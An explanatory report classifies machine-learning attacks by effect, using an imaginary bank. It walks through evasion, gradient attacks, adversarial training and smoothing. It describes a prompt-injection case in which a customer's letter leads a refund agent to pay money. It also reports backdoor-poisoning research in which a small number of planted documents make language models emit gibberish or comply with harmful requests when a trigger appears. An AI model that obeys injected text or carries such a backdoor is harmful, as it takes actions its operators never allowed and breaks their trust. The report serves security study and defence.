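# Classifying machine-learning vulnerabilities by effect: degraded performance, unauthorised actions and extraction of model information

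## The three categories and the terms needed to read them

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which came out in November 2023, list three kinds of unintended behaviour that attackers can cause in a machine-learning system:

- wrong predictions ("affecting the model's classification or regression performance");
- actions that someone had no right to take ("allowing users to perform unauthorised actions");
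- leaks about the model itself ("extracting sensitive model information").

This report sorts vulnerabilities into three *effect categories*. A *performance effect* occurs when an attacker makes a model's predictions wrong, in general or on chosen inputs. An *unauthorised action* is anything a person does through an AI system without permission. *Extraction* means obtaining protected information about a model, such as its internal numbers, its design, its instructions or the data that went into it.

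Two government bodies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), led the publication. Agencies from sixteen other countries joined them, and CISA put the number of co-sealing organisations at 23. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) posted the same text on 27 November. The agencies wrote mainly for providers, meaning any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a bank that commissions a chatbot is a provider even if it has never trained a model.

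The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning. They define a machine-learning application as one that contains software components (models) that let computers recognise patterns in data without a human having programmed the rules, and that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. They exclude rule-based systems in a note. For example, if a bank blocks every transfer above £10,000 to a new payee, a thief who gets around the block by sending £9,999 has exploited a fixed rule, not a machine-learning vulnerability.

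The agencies use *adversarial machine learning* to mean the exploitation of "fundamental vulnerabilities in ML components", which include hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. Researchers also use the term for the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Some publications define its scope more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of these systems and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cyber security. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), excludes the theft of a model through a vulnerability in a network device, because the thief never interferes with the model's training, inputs or outputs. A classification by effect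 clearly includes that theft, because the thief obtains the model. One practical advantage of classifying by effect is that it doesn't require first deciding whether an attack is hacking or adversarial machine learning.

The agencies write that the unintended behaviours "can include" these three, so they do not claim that the list is complete or that its categories are mutually exclusive. Their wording therefore does not support assigning every attack to exactly one category.

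The agencies also separate means from effects, naming prompt injection and data poisoning directly below the list as ways to achieve the effects. *Prompt injection* is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to give one. *Poisoning* is the corruption of training data, or of the training process, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Neither belongs on the list as a further category, because one technique can lead to many results. AISI Japan links prompt injection to nine impacts in the published literature, from leaks of training data to corruption of internal records. It also links a single impact, model malfunction, to six of its twelve attack methods.

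### Models, training and agents

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. A fraud classifier scores every card payment and blocks the suspicious ones. A customer-service agent answers messages, looks up accounts and can pay small refunds. The bank and its numbers are imaginary.

A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters* or *weights*. For a function f with parameters θ, the output for an input x is f(x; θ). In the fraud classifier, x describes one payment (the amount, the hour, the shop, the distance from the last purchase) and the output is a score between 0 and 1.

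*Training* is the stage that sets θ. In its most common form, supervised learning, the developers collect n past examples. Each pairs an input xᵢ with the right answer yᵢ, here 1 for a payment that investigators confirmed as fraud and 0 for a legitimate one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the average error small:

choose θ to minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss function, L, measures how far an output is from the right answer. The model learns what fraud looks like from examples, rather than from a description written by someone at the bank. Whoever creates and labels the data therefore has a direct influence on the model's behaviour, as NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) pointed out.

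*Classification* means predicting one of a fixed set of labels. The bank uses two labels, "fraud" and "legitimate", and labels a payment "fraud" if its score is above 0.8. *Regression* means predicting a quantity on a continuous scale, such as how many pounds the bank could lose on a payment.

After training, the model is put to use, a stage engineers call deployment or inference. New payments arrive for which nobody yet knows the right answers, and θ normally stays fixed. Some developers keep training a deployed model using feedback from its daily work, which NCSC's *Machine learning principles* calls continual learning. This gives an attacker a way to influence the training data while the model is running.

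A *language model* predicts text. It learns from a very large amount of writing which words are likely to come next, and it answers a request by producing a likely continuation. Developers usually put standing instructions before the user's words, and the model receives both as text, along with any document the user attaches. An *agent* is an AI system that can act through tools. Vassilev and colleagues mention web browsing and a command line among the tools that developers give to language models. The bank's agent has one tool for reading account records and another for issuing refunds.

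The formula above shows what attackers target in two of the effect categories. An attacker who wants wrong predictions can alter x, corrupt the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) or tamper with θ. An attacker who wants to extract information tries to learn θ, the form of f, or whether a particular pair was among the examples. The third category, unauthorised actions, depends on who has permission to do what and on how the surrounding software uses the model's output, neither of which appears in the formula. If a chatbot without tools outputs "refund approved", the result is only a false statement, but in an agent with access to the payment system the same output can move money.

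### One attack for each category

A thief with a stolen card number wants to buy electronics. A large purchase at three in the morning, from a shop the cardholder has never used, would score 0.93. The thief instead splits the purchase into orders of more ordinary amounts, placed at ordinary hours. Each scores 0.74 and goes through. The thief has changed nothing inside the bank, but the classifier's output for these payments is wrong. This is a performance effect, and the technique is called *evasion*, which means altering an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong.

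The second attacker is a customer who wants a refund that the bank's rules do not allow. She sends the agent a supporting letter containing a passage that reads like an instruction from the bank to its own software. The agent follows it and pays the refund. She was allowed to send a letter but not to approve a refund, so the payment is an unauthorised action, achieved through prompt injection. She is also a user in the agencies' sense, someone who provides inputs and receives outputs. If a stranger had planted the passage in a document that an innocent customer then forwarded, the effect would have been the same, so it makes little sense to read "users" so strictly that this case is excluded.

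*Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy of the model, from its responses to queries. For example, a fraud ring opens several dozen accounts, makes thousands of small payments and records which ones the bank blocks. It then uses those records to train a model that matches the bank's decisions on most payments. The bank's classifier has made no unusual errors, and nobody has done anything with an account that its holder could not do. However, the ring can now test fraudulent payments on its copy until it finds some that pass. Extraction can therefore prepare for an attack that degrades performance, and some attacks fall under several categories at once.

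### Weakness, technique, effect and harm

Writers on AI security often use "vulnerability", "attack" and "impact" loosely, and arguments about classification become confused when one person is sorting weaknesses and another consequences. Avoiding this confusion requires four separate terms. A *weakness* is a property of the system that makes an attack possible. A *technique* is how an attacker exploits it. The *effect* is the change in what the system does or reveals. The *harm* is what people or organisations suffer as a result.

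| Category | Weakness | Technique | Effect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance effect | Modest changes to a payment can move its score below the threshold | Evasion | The classifier labels fraud as legitimate | The cardholder or the bank loses money |
| Unauthorised action | The model has no firm boundary between instructions and the text it processes | Prompt injection | The agent pays a refund that the customer could not approve | The bank loses money, and other customers copy the trick |
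| Extraction | Every answer carries some information about the model | Model extraction | The fraud ring holds a working copy | Later frauds succeed more often |

Weaknesses and techniques call for different remedies. Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by strictly separating data from commands. According to ADS Advance's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), the NCSC cautioned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, because language models do not make that separation and complete prevention may never be possible. A filter that catches injected text seen before blocks one use of the technique but leaves the weakness in place. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) catalogues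 weaknesses rather than attacks and identifies 31 classes, most of them unlike the flaws of traditional software. Techniques can also be listed separately from attackers' goals. The NCSC's 2026 paper maps seven attack classes to eight goals, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

How much harm an effect causes depends on how the model is used and on the system around it. AISI Japan gives two examples of final harm: leaked training data from a diagnostic system violates patients' privacy, and abnormal outputs in automated driving cause traffic accidents. An error of the same size in a film recommender would only lead someone to watch a film they dislike. The wider system can also stop an effect before it causes harm. If the bank's staff ring the cardholder before an expensive order ships, the classifier's mistake leads only to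 a phone call. For this reason, NCSC tells designers to work out what an attack on one component would do to the whole system, and suggests rule-based controls outside the model. A fixed limit on refunds, for example, would reduce what an attacker could gain from each success, though the agent would be just as easy to fool.

### Threat models

To judge how serious a reported attack is for the bank, its engineers need to know what the attacker started with. Researchers record this in a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

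Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (how its computations fit together) and the settings that governed its training. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system and its defences against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing about the system and at most can send inputs and look at the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical because they go through the interface that any customer uses. A *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, the parameters but not the training data, or data that statistically resembles the training data.

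An attacker can learn more about a system without breaking into it. Suppose the bank announces that it built its agent on a particular open-source language model. An attacker can download the same model, develop an attack on it in private and then try that attack on the bank's agent. NCSC calls this a transfer attack, and advises organisations to weigh the benefits of publishing such details against the help they give attackers.

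What the attacker can change matters as much. The thief with the stolen card controls only inputs, in this case his own payments. Control over training data is rarer and lasts longer. If the bank retrains its classifier every month on resolved disputes, a group of customers can plant wrong examples in the next training set by falsely reporting genuine purchases as fraud. If investigators check each report, these customers have less power because they supply the payments but not the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under that restriction clean-label poisoning. The fraud ring has *query access*, meaning it can submit inputs and see the answers, which is enough for many extraction attacks. A dishonest employee or supplier might control the parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm.

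An attack's success rate means little unless the attacker's level of access is also stated. An attack on a bank's classifier might work 95% of the time for someone who holds the model's weights but 10% of the time for someone with only a customer account. The relevant figure for the bank is 10% unless the weights leak, in which case it becomes 95%.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

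An older scheme in security engineering sorts compromises by the property the system loses. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can obtain information. *Integrity* means that data and systems stay correct and do what their owners intended. *Availability* means that people entitled to a service have timely and reliable access to it. According to NCSC, machine-learning systems had already suffered compromises of all three by 2022. NIST's taxonomy also starts from these properties, and a new edition centred on agents is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

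Extraction is a loss of confidentiality. Performance effects are losses of integrity, and so are most unauthorised actions, although an agent that sends one customer's records to another also breaches confidentiality. NCSC and CISA name availability among the aims of their guidelines in the opening summary, but none of their three effects clearly covers its loss. For example, an attacker could slow the bank's classifier with inputs that take unusually long to process, until genuine payments time out. AISI Japan lists this impact as computational waste. The attacker has caused no wrong prediction and learned nothing about the model, and the delay is hard to call an unauthorised action.

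## Altered inputs that cause wrong predictions

Every classifier makes some mistakes without an attacker's help. Telling those mistakes apart from a performance effect takes two measures of error. *Ordinary error* is the chance that the model mislabels a case drawn at random from the kind of data it meets in use:

ordinary error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

*Error under attack* is the chance that such a case has at least one permitted change, d, that makes the model wrong:

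error under attack = P(f(x + d) ≠ y for some d in S)

Here f(x) is the label the model assigns to x, and S is the set of changes an attacker can make without altering the right answer. Image researchers usually let S contain every change that changes no pixel's value by more than a small amount, ε. For the thief with the stolen card, S contains the ways of splitting and timing his orders that still get him the electronics.

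An attack degrades performance when it makes the model's error larger than it would otherwise be, on one input or across many. Evasion attacks do this by changing the input x, while poisoning and backdoor attacks change the model f itself.

S always includes the option of changing nothing, so error under attack can't be lower than ordinary error, but it can be far higher. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple statistical model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary images. They then altered the images by lightening or darkening each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). The model mislabelled 99% of the altered images, although people can read such digits easily.

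A regression model is rarely exactly right, so the useful quantity is how wrong an attacker can make it:

largest error on one case = max over d in S of |f(x + d) − y|

The average over many cases gives a figure for the whole model. When nobody knows the true value yet, as with next week's weather, researchers instead measure how much the prediction changes, |f(x + d) − f(x)|.

### A linear example

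Suppose the bank also has a model that detects forged cheques from 1,000 measurements of a scanned image. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "forged" and a negative total means "genuine". Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and one forged cheque scores +0.8.

The forger changes each measurement by 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2, so the model labels the cheque genuine.

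The forger succeeds because there are so many measurements. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if n features have weights of average size m and each feature moves by ε, the score can move by εmn. With ten measurements instead of 1,000, the same change to each measurement would shift the score by 0.01. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, also treats the large number of inputs in image classification as a potential cause of this vulnerability.

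The direction of each change matters as much as the number of changes. If the 1,000 changes went up or down at random, most would cancel out and the typical shift would be about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000), so random scanner noise of the same size would almost never change the prediction for this cheque.

The result also depends on ε. A change of 0.04 per measurement brings the score to exactly zero, so the cheque counts towards error under attack if S allows changes of 0.05 but not if it allows only 0.03. A claim that a model is "robust" is meaningless unless it specifies S.

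Now suppose the same total is a regression output, the predicted loss on an account in thousands of pounds, and the true loss is £800. The same changes move the prediction from £800 to −£200, an error of £1,000. In regression, every shift in the output causes some error, even if it would be too small to move a classifier's score across the boundary. Changes half as large, for example, would cause an error of £500 here, but would leave the cheque classifier's score at +0.3 and its label correct.

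### How attackers find the change

In a neural network, the numbers pass through many layers, so no single list of weights shows which way to push each feature. The *gradient* supplies that information. It gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each feature increased slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust θ; an attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

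x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The attack changes every input feature by ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss. With ε = 0.25, one neural network mislabelled 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A rule that sends low-confidence predictions to a human would have caught few of these errors.

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and moves the input back into S if the step took it outside.

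Goodfellow and colleagues thought these attacks work because neural networks behave almost linearly, like a larger version of the cheque model. That explanation is disputed, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary evidence that networks behave less linearly along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The attacks don't depend on the explanation being right, since PGD needs the gradient to be informative only over a short step.

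An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and seeing how the score changes. For the cheque model, each estimate takes about 1,000 queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and gradually move it towards the one he wants to use, checking that the label stays wrong. He can also train a substitute model, as the fraud ring did, and attack that. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers who can choose their queries from weaker ones who can only collect inputs and outputs that others produced.

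An attacker may be able to make only a few queries. Each query to the bank's fraud classifier is a payment attempt, and the bank may block the card after a few refusals. Lack of access also makes the attack less effective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested a defended image classifier against a seven-step PGD attack. The classifier labelled 50.0% of images correctly when the attack used the classifier's own gradients, and 64.2% when the same attack used those of a separately trained copy.

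### Digits, road signs and weather forecasts

Mądry and colleagues also trained a small, undefended network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they applied the one-step gradient attack, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing.

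In that experiment the attacker edits the pixels directly. To fool a camera, an attacker must instead alter a physical object in a way that still works as distance, angle and light change. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used the weights of a road-sign network to decide where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign in 100% of the images they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They tested a sign classifier, not a complete vehicle, which would also have to find the sign in the scene and might check it against a map. However, Vassilev and colleagues list cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

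Weather forecasting is a regression task. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, a leading forecasting model. GenCast takes two successive snapshots of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the next, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. The researchers assumed that the attacker has the model's weights and controls one of the roughly 100 satellites that supply forecasters with data.

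They drew 100 sites from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, picked a date in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days earlier. They capped the added noise at 0.25% of the normal spread between a short-range forecast and the forecasters' later estimate of the same conditions. At that cap, the attack raised the forecasts on average by:

- 30.7 metres per second for wind speed;
- 24.6 °C for temperature;
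- 221 mm for rainfall over twelve hours.

Much less noise, about 0.08% for wind and temperature and under 0.05% for rain, was enough to make the model forecast extreme weather. The attack could also hide real danger. In data from 2005, it moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Imgrund and colleagues also tested a statistical detector built with perfect knowledge of the normal noise, which no real forecaster has. It caught about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rainfall attacks.

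These results are stronger evidence that the model is sensitive than that someone could carry out the attack. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, whereas a real attacker would control only some of the raw readings behind it and would have to keep up the manipulation as new forecasts replaced old ones. Keeping the weights secret would help more here than in most fields, because GenCast's time step is twelve hours and 1,000 queries, a low number for an attack without the weights, would take about 500 days. Two other groups found similar weaknesses. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) steered forecasts for chosen places with inputs that stayed close to the originals. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced large deviations from small changes to the starting conditions.

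### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train on attacks. Where ordinary training makes the average loss small, *adversarial training* makes the average worst-case loss small:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over d in S of L(f(xᵢ + d; θ), yᵢ) ]

The developer alters a batch of examples to fool the current model, trains the model on them with their correct labels, and repeats this throughout training. Each example takes more computation because the developer has to run an attack before training the model on it.

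If the worst-case loss on an input were small, no permitted change to that input could fool the model. Nobody can calculate the true worst case for large networks, so developers use PGD to estimate it. A good result means only that the attacks they tried did not work. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with a large ε, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Any published accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

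Mądry and colleagues got much better results by training against PGD. Their MNIST network labelled 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they let the attack change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate under attack and 87.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 95.2% on ordinary photographs for the same network with normal training.

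Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The defended network loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains about 46 on attacked ones, if the normally trained network gets every attacked image wrong. If all mistakes are also equally serious, the defence is worthwhile only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For the bank, missing a fraud probably costs more than wrongly blocking a payment, which would lower that threshold.

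More recent figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with the best normally trained models. The leaderboard tests every model with the same four attack methods. ImageNet, in the last row, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Best normally trained model, ordinary images |
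|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved greatly since 2017, but the best model still mislabels about a quarter of the images under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed or researchers may have turned to other work. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained ones, partly because the normally trained models have better designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model to a normally trained one of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. On easy tasks, training for robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's ordinary error from 0.94% to 0.84% by adding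 altered images to its training.

Altered images can also cause wrong predictions in models that process images and text together. Many of these models rely on CLIP, a network that maps pictures and descriptions into a common numerical form. One example is LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, 2026). *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy across eight image collections averages 61.4% on ordinary images and 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255. The defence it proposes kept 68.93% accuracy at the same limit on one narrower task, recognising cat and dog breeds.

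An attacker can fool a vision language model using only part of it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the gradients of the image-reading part but not those of the language model. The error may be a false caption or a wrong answer instead of a wrong label, so researchers measure those too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores both at image changes of 4/255 and 8/255.

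### Randomised smoothing

A stronger attack may still succeed against a model that has had adversarial training. *Randomised smoothing* rules this out for small enough changes to the input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning label comes up with probability p, where p is above one half. Then no change shorter than R can alter the result:

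R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies agree (p = 0.9), R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 99% agree, R rises to 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the least favourable classifier that fits the observed p has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even with that classifier, the winning label keeps more than half the votes until the change reaches length R.

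This guarantee is stronger than any that adversarial training offers, but it ensures only that the label will stay the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. The system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of failure, which the operator can set. An input that gets no certificate may still be safe. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call such certificates sound but not complete.

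The certified changes are also small. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Stickers on a stop sign change many pixels by a large amount, so a certificate of that size would not cover them.

The noise that protects the classifier also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used a second model to remove noise from the copies before classifying them, and trained the classifier on the cases where this denoising worked worst. They reached 74% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 79% ordinary accuracy, though on a sample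 of only 100 images.

Long computing time is another drawback. The original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet images took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *RRISE* (2026). Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the work from 2,000 runs per image to 51. In exchange, their guarantee limits the average rate of wrongly approved inputs and no longer covers each input individually, and the share of images certified at a radius of 0.14 fell from 70.06% to 56.11%.

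### Attack or accident

Mud on a stop sign could cause the same misreading as a set of stickers. A model can also fail when nothing has interfered with its inputs. Suppose a bank trained its fraud classifier in years when few customers travelled. When travel picks up, the classifier starts blocking genuine payments from abroad. Its ordinary error rises because customers' behaviour has changed, even though nobody has deliberately altered an input.

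Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from adversarial machine learning, and there are good reasons to require an adversary. Every useful model makes some errors, so without that requirement every model would have a security vulnerability and the term would not help anyone decide what to fix. Chosen changes can also affect a model far more than random noise of the same size. In the cheque example, noise moved the score by about 0.03 and chosen changes moved it by 1.0. Protection against random noise does little against attacks. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly noisy digits, the networks still mislabelled between 86% and 91% of the digits altered by the gradient method. An attacker can also repeat a successful attack as often as he likes.

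The arguments against the requirement are that the weakness exists before anyone exploits it and that the person who has to deal with the error may be unable to tell what caused it. A forecaster whose detector catches 3% of manipulations can't wait for proof of an attacker before acting. Some remedies work whether or not there is an attacker. A smoothing certificate, for example, holds for any change within its radius, including one produced by a faulty sensor. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural images, with no attacker involved, and found that a form of adversarial training improved their results, though often with trade-offs.

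If random noise stays within S, an attacker could deliberately cause any mistake that the noise causes. A model that fails a noise test therefore also fails the corresponding attack test, but passing the noise test is only weak evidence that it would pass the attack test. An attacker may not need to alter the input at all. A thief who learns that the fraud classifier performs badly on payments to newly opened shops can buy from those shops.

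Distinguishing vulnerabilities from incidents resolves most of the disagreement. A vulnerability exists if someone with realistically obtainable access could cause the error or choose when to benefit from it. An incident is an attack only if someone actually did so. Mud splashing onto a stop sign is an accident, but the classifier has a vulnerability if anyone with a handful of mud could reproduce the misreading. The blocked holiday payments are a reliability problem because a thief gains nothing from them. But if the bank responds by relaxing its checks on all foreign payments, thieves can move their purchases abroad, and the same change in population has led to a security vulnerability.

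## Corrupted training data that causes wrong predictions

With evasion, an attacker must alter every input he wants the model to get wrong, whereas one successful poisoning attack can affect predictions for as long as the model stays in use. An attacker may use poisoning to make the model worse overall, to cause errors on a few chosen cases, or to plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

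### What each aim requires

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud classifier each month on a million payments. A group that wants to make the classifier less accurate overall could file thousands of false disputes. The group needs a noticeable share of the data, because its false reports compete with honest ones about similar payments, but it doesn't need to control anything after training. The bank would see accuracy fall on payments whose labels it trusts. If it tests the classifier on labels from the same disputes, the false reports distort the test too and make the fall look smaller than it is.

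An attacker who wants to cause errors only on chosen cases needs far less poisoned data. Suppose a fraud ring plans to use stolen cards at one online shop. It first makes 300 large purchases there with its own cards and disputes none of them. Every label is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning, but the classifier may learn that large payments to that shop are safe. The 300 payments make up 0.03% of the training set, and overall accuracy barely changes. The bank could detect the change by measuring accuracy separately for each shop, but otherwise it will probably find out from cardholders' complaints.

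Someone who can edit a model's weights can make it produce errors of their choice without altering its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

To plant a backdoor, the ring spreads its purchases over many shops, each for an amount ending in 37 pence and made at 37 minutes past the hour. If the classifier learns that this combination, the trigger, means "legitimate", the ring can later give stolen-card payments the same two features. The ring has to control some training examples and be able to include the trigger in any payment it wants misclassified. Accuracy figures for each shop won't reveal the backdoor, because few ordinary payments contain the trigger.

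### The mean and the median

The simplest regression model predicts the same number every time, the mean of its training values. Suppose 99 of 100 values are 100 and an attacker plants one value of 1,100:

prediction = (99 × 100 + 1,100) / 100 = 110

Suppose a model predicts the mean of 100 training values, each equal to 100. If an attacker replaces one value with 1,100, the prediction rises from 100 to 110. In general, raising one of n values by D raises the mean by D/n, and nothing limits D. Replacing the same value with 100,100 would raise the prediction to 1,100.

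The mean minimises the average squared error, which gives a training value more influence the further it lies from the prediction. The median minimises the average absolute error, so a value's distance from the prediction doesn't affect its influence. The median of 100 ordered values is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. Here both are 100, so the prediction stays at 100 whether the planted value is 1,100 or a billion. The attacker would have to supply half the values to change it.

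The planted value leaves the median unchanged here only because the honest values are identical. If they were the whole numbers from 51 to 149, one high planted value would move the median from 100 to 100.5, still much less than the mean's shift of 10.

The median ignores genuine extreme values as well as false ones. If the values are a bank's losses in pounds on 100 accounts, and the 1,100 is a real fraud, the total loss is £11,000. A budget based on the mean, £110 per account, covers this loss, but one based on the median falls £1,000 short. The median is also less precise on clean, normally distributed data, where it needs about 57% more values to match the mean's precision.

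A compromise is to cap extreme values. With a cap of £200, the planted value moves the mean only to £101, but a genuine loss of £1,100 also counts as £200. A higher cap keeps more information from rare, genuine values but gives the poison more influence. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analyse this trade-off in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*.

Halder and colleagues also study how fast the damage grows with the poisoned share. In the mean example, a second planted value doubles the shift from 10 to 20, which quadruples the squared error from 100 to 400. They prove that damage generally grows with the square of the poisoned share if the training objective is smooth and the clean model is at its optimum. However, the language models they trained on partly corrupted text did not follow this rule. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose roughly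 as a fractional power of the poisoned share.

Halder and colleagues reproduce such power laws in a simplified regression model whose data include rare, very large values, using the best cap for each level of poison. Suppose the chance of a value above t falls as 1/t². If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data, the damage grows as the square root of the poisoned share, so removing three-quarters of the poison only halves the damage. If data are much more plentiful than parameters, the same removal cuts the damage by three-quarters. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in language models.

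### How many documents a backdoor needs

Adding clean data reduces the effect of a planted value on the mean. Among 10,000 values, the planted value of 1,100 would move the prediction by only 0.1. Earlier researchers assumed that clean data would dilute poison in language models in a similar way, and they measured poison as a percentage of the training text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in October 2025.

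Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that linked a trigger phrase to random text, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs on different amounts of data.

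At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

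A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger. In the mean example, every clean value reduces the planted value's influence on the average. If a model in effect kept a separate average for inputs with the trigger, the planted examples would be the only data in it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also planted a narrow range of behaviours, and more complex ones may need more data. In a separate experiment, they made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

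### What later experiments changed

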